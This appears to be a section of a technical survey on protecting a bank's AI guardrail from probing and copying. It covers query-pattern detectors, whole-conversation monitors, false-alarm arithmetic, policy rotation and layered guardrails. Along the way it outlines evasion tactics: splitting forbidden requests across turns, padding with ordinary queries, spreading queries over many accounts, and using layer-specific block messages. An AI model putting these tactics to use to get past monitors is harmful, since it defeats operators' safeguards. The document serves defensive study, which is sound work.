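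### Auditing sequences of queries

An operator can also look for patterns in what an account sends. An older method, HODA, shows how this worked for image classifiers. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues noticed that a classifier settles on its answer to a typical image early in training and to an unusual one late. They saved versions of the classifier at 11 points in its training and checked how early those versions agreed on each image that a user sent. HODA then compared the user's mix of easy and hard images with the normal mix:

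distance = 1 − correlation between the two mixes

HODA flagged the account if the distance exceeded the largest one in a big sample of normal sequences. After 100 queries per account, it caught every simulated attacker in the main tests and wrongly flagged 0.02% of honest users.

Those honest users were simulated too. The researchers drew their images from the same collections used to test the classifiers, so the users resembled one another far more than a bank's customers do. An attacker could also mix in ordinary images. If these made up 90% of the queries, the attack would need ten times as many queries, and HODA still caught most such attacks when it monitored accounts for longer. The researchers assumed that each user has one account, tied to an email address or phone number, so an attacker with many accounts could stay below 100 queries on each.

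How well a detector works can depend heavily on how the attacker chooses queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested three other detectors on batches of 50 queries:

| Detector | QEDKS batches flagged | SeqKD batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

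QEDKS is easy to recognise because it expands three starting questions into nearly 1,000 similar ones. SeqKD takes its questions from a fixed pool, 80% of which came from real users' conversations, so its questions look like ordinary traffic. The figures for honest users mean very little, because a detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of four.

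These detectors read only the requests, so the bank could put them in front of a guardrail without changing the detectors. The bank could also check the guardrail's decisions, since someone mapping the rules is likely to get more refusals than a customer. But a patient copier who sends real customers' questions would be as hard to detect as SeqKD.

### Guardrails that follow a whole conversation

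Most guardrails judge one exchange at a time, which lets someone split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The framework of Mishra and colleagues scores the whole conversation. It measures how far the subject has drifted from the user's original purpose, adds up the sensitive details revealed so far, and tracks whether the model is refusing less often.

Most of the testing used artificial conversations of eight user turns, half of them harmful and half harmless on matching topics. A simple weighted sum of the three signals barely beat guessing. At the setting that caught 90% of harmful conversations in tuning, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. This was partly because harmless questions about people such as Marie Curie contained more names and places than the harmful ones, which raised their scores.

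A small neural network trained on the same signals did much better, raising false alarms in 0.8% of harmless conversations. On average, it detected the attack with fewer than two of the eight turns left. By then, much of the harmful exchange had taken place. In the same test, a version trained to depend less on the type of attack raised false alarms in 29% of harmless conversations.

Mishra and colleagues designed the framework to catch harm that builds up over a conversation and didn't test it on extraction. Someone copying a guardrail can ask 4,000 unrelated questions, each in its own conversation, and none of those conversations would show much drift. The bank would have to keep a record for each account to notice the pattern.

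The suggested responses are more widely useful. The operator first warns the user and asks what they want, then adds checks such as an extra login step, then switches to a stricter model, and ends the conversation only if the risk persists. The milder responses are suitable when detection is uncertain because they disrupt a wrongly flagged user less.

### Few probers among many users

Even an apparently accurate detector will mostly flag honest users if probers are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom are probing its guardrail, and its detector catches 95% of probers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 probers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged accounts will belong to a prober.

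In general, if π is the share of users who are probers, t the share of probers caught and f the share of honest users wrongly flagged, then

share of flagged accounts that are probers = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is this small, the result depends mostly on f:

| Honest users wrongly flagged | Probers flagged | Honest users flagged | Probers among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
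| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

If the service closed every flagged account at the 1% rate, it would lose about 105 honest users for each prober it removed. At HODA's rates, it would flag all 100 probers and 200 honest users, but only if real users were as similar to one another as the simulated ones were.

A second check can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 probers and 100 honest users flagged. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a customer who asks unusual questions would tend to look suspicious to both detectors. Repeating the check over time increases false alarms. If an honest user has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each month, and each month is independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year is about 11%.

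Probers would be more common in some groups of accounts than in others. Perhaps 1 in 10 new accounts that had received 20 refusals would be a prober, and about 91% of the accounts the same detector flagged in that group would be probers. The bank could therefore run the detector only on a small group of accounts picked out by simpler checks, though it would miss probers who avoided refusals.

### Changing the policy over time

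Frequent changes shorten the useful life of a surrogate or a list of inferred rules, which hinders an attacker more than a thief.

The bank has limited room to make such changes. It can't permit investment advice every other week to confuse people who study its guardrail. It can add temporary rules, but each one blocks something customers could ask about the day before. The bank would mostly have to keep R the same and change φ, for example by switching between guardrails that enforce the same rules but make different mistakes.

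Switching between guardrails at random comes closest to giving a guardrail a key. Suppose the bank has three guardrails with no gaps in common and picks one at random for each request. A request that exploits a gap in one guardrail gets through a third of the time, but someone who sends it five times has an 87% chance of getting it through at least once. If each account always gets the same guardrail, repetition doesn't help, and a request that gets through on one account fails on about two-thirds of the others. However, two customers may then get different answers to the same question, which the bank would struggle to justify if one complained.

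Changing a guardrail's written policy may also fail to change its decisions. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on guardrails that check images. They showed each model the same picture under policies that required different decisions. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a family policy blocks. Their main score gives credit only when a model handles such a change correctly.

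The six specialised guardrails that Song and colleagues tested scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. Their own guardrail, trained on matched pairs of policies, scored 72.1. These results may not hold for text, though *LPG* also reports a text guardrail that kept its verdict after the relevant rule was deleted. If the bank's guardrail behaves like this, the bank cannot count on a new rule to confuse attackers or protect customers until it has tested that the rule works.

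### Adding layers with different weaknesses

Extra layers make an attack harder even for someone who has never studied the guardrail. In the earlier example, the bank's guardrail missed 10 of 40 forbidden requests and wrongly blocked 6 of 60 harmless ones. The effect of adding a second guardrail with the same error rates depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| The second guardrail's mistakes | Forbidden requests let through (of 40) | Harmless requests blocked (of 60) |
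|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first's | 10 | 6 |
| Independent of the first's | 2.5 | 11.4 |
| Never the same as the first's | 0 | 12 |

If the two guardrails make independent mistakes, someone trying forbidden requests at random would need 16 attempts on average to find a gap instead of 4. But honest customers would have almost twice as many questions wrongly blocked, and each request would need more computing. Layers do less to prevent stealing, because a surrogate can learn the combined decisions of two guardrails just as it learns those of one. The copy might even be a better product, since the combined filter misses fewer forbidden requests.

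Layers also work better if outsiders can't tell them apart. The attackers who succeeded 71% of the time against McKenzie and colleagues' layered safeguards could see which layer had blocked each request. The bank could remove that clue by showing the same message whichever layer blocks a request.

It is hard to find two guardrails that make independent mistakes. Guardrails from different companies may have been trained on the same public datasets, and the small classifiers that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained on Llama Guard's labels probably inherited some of its errors. Many monitors also mainly catch what the model would refuse anyway. Before paying for a second guardrail, the bank could run both on the same forbidden requests and count how many get past both.
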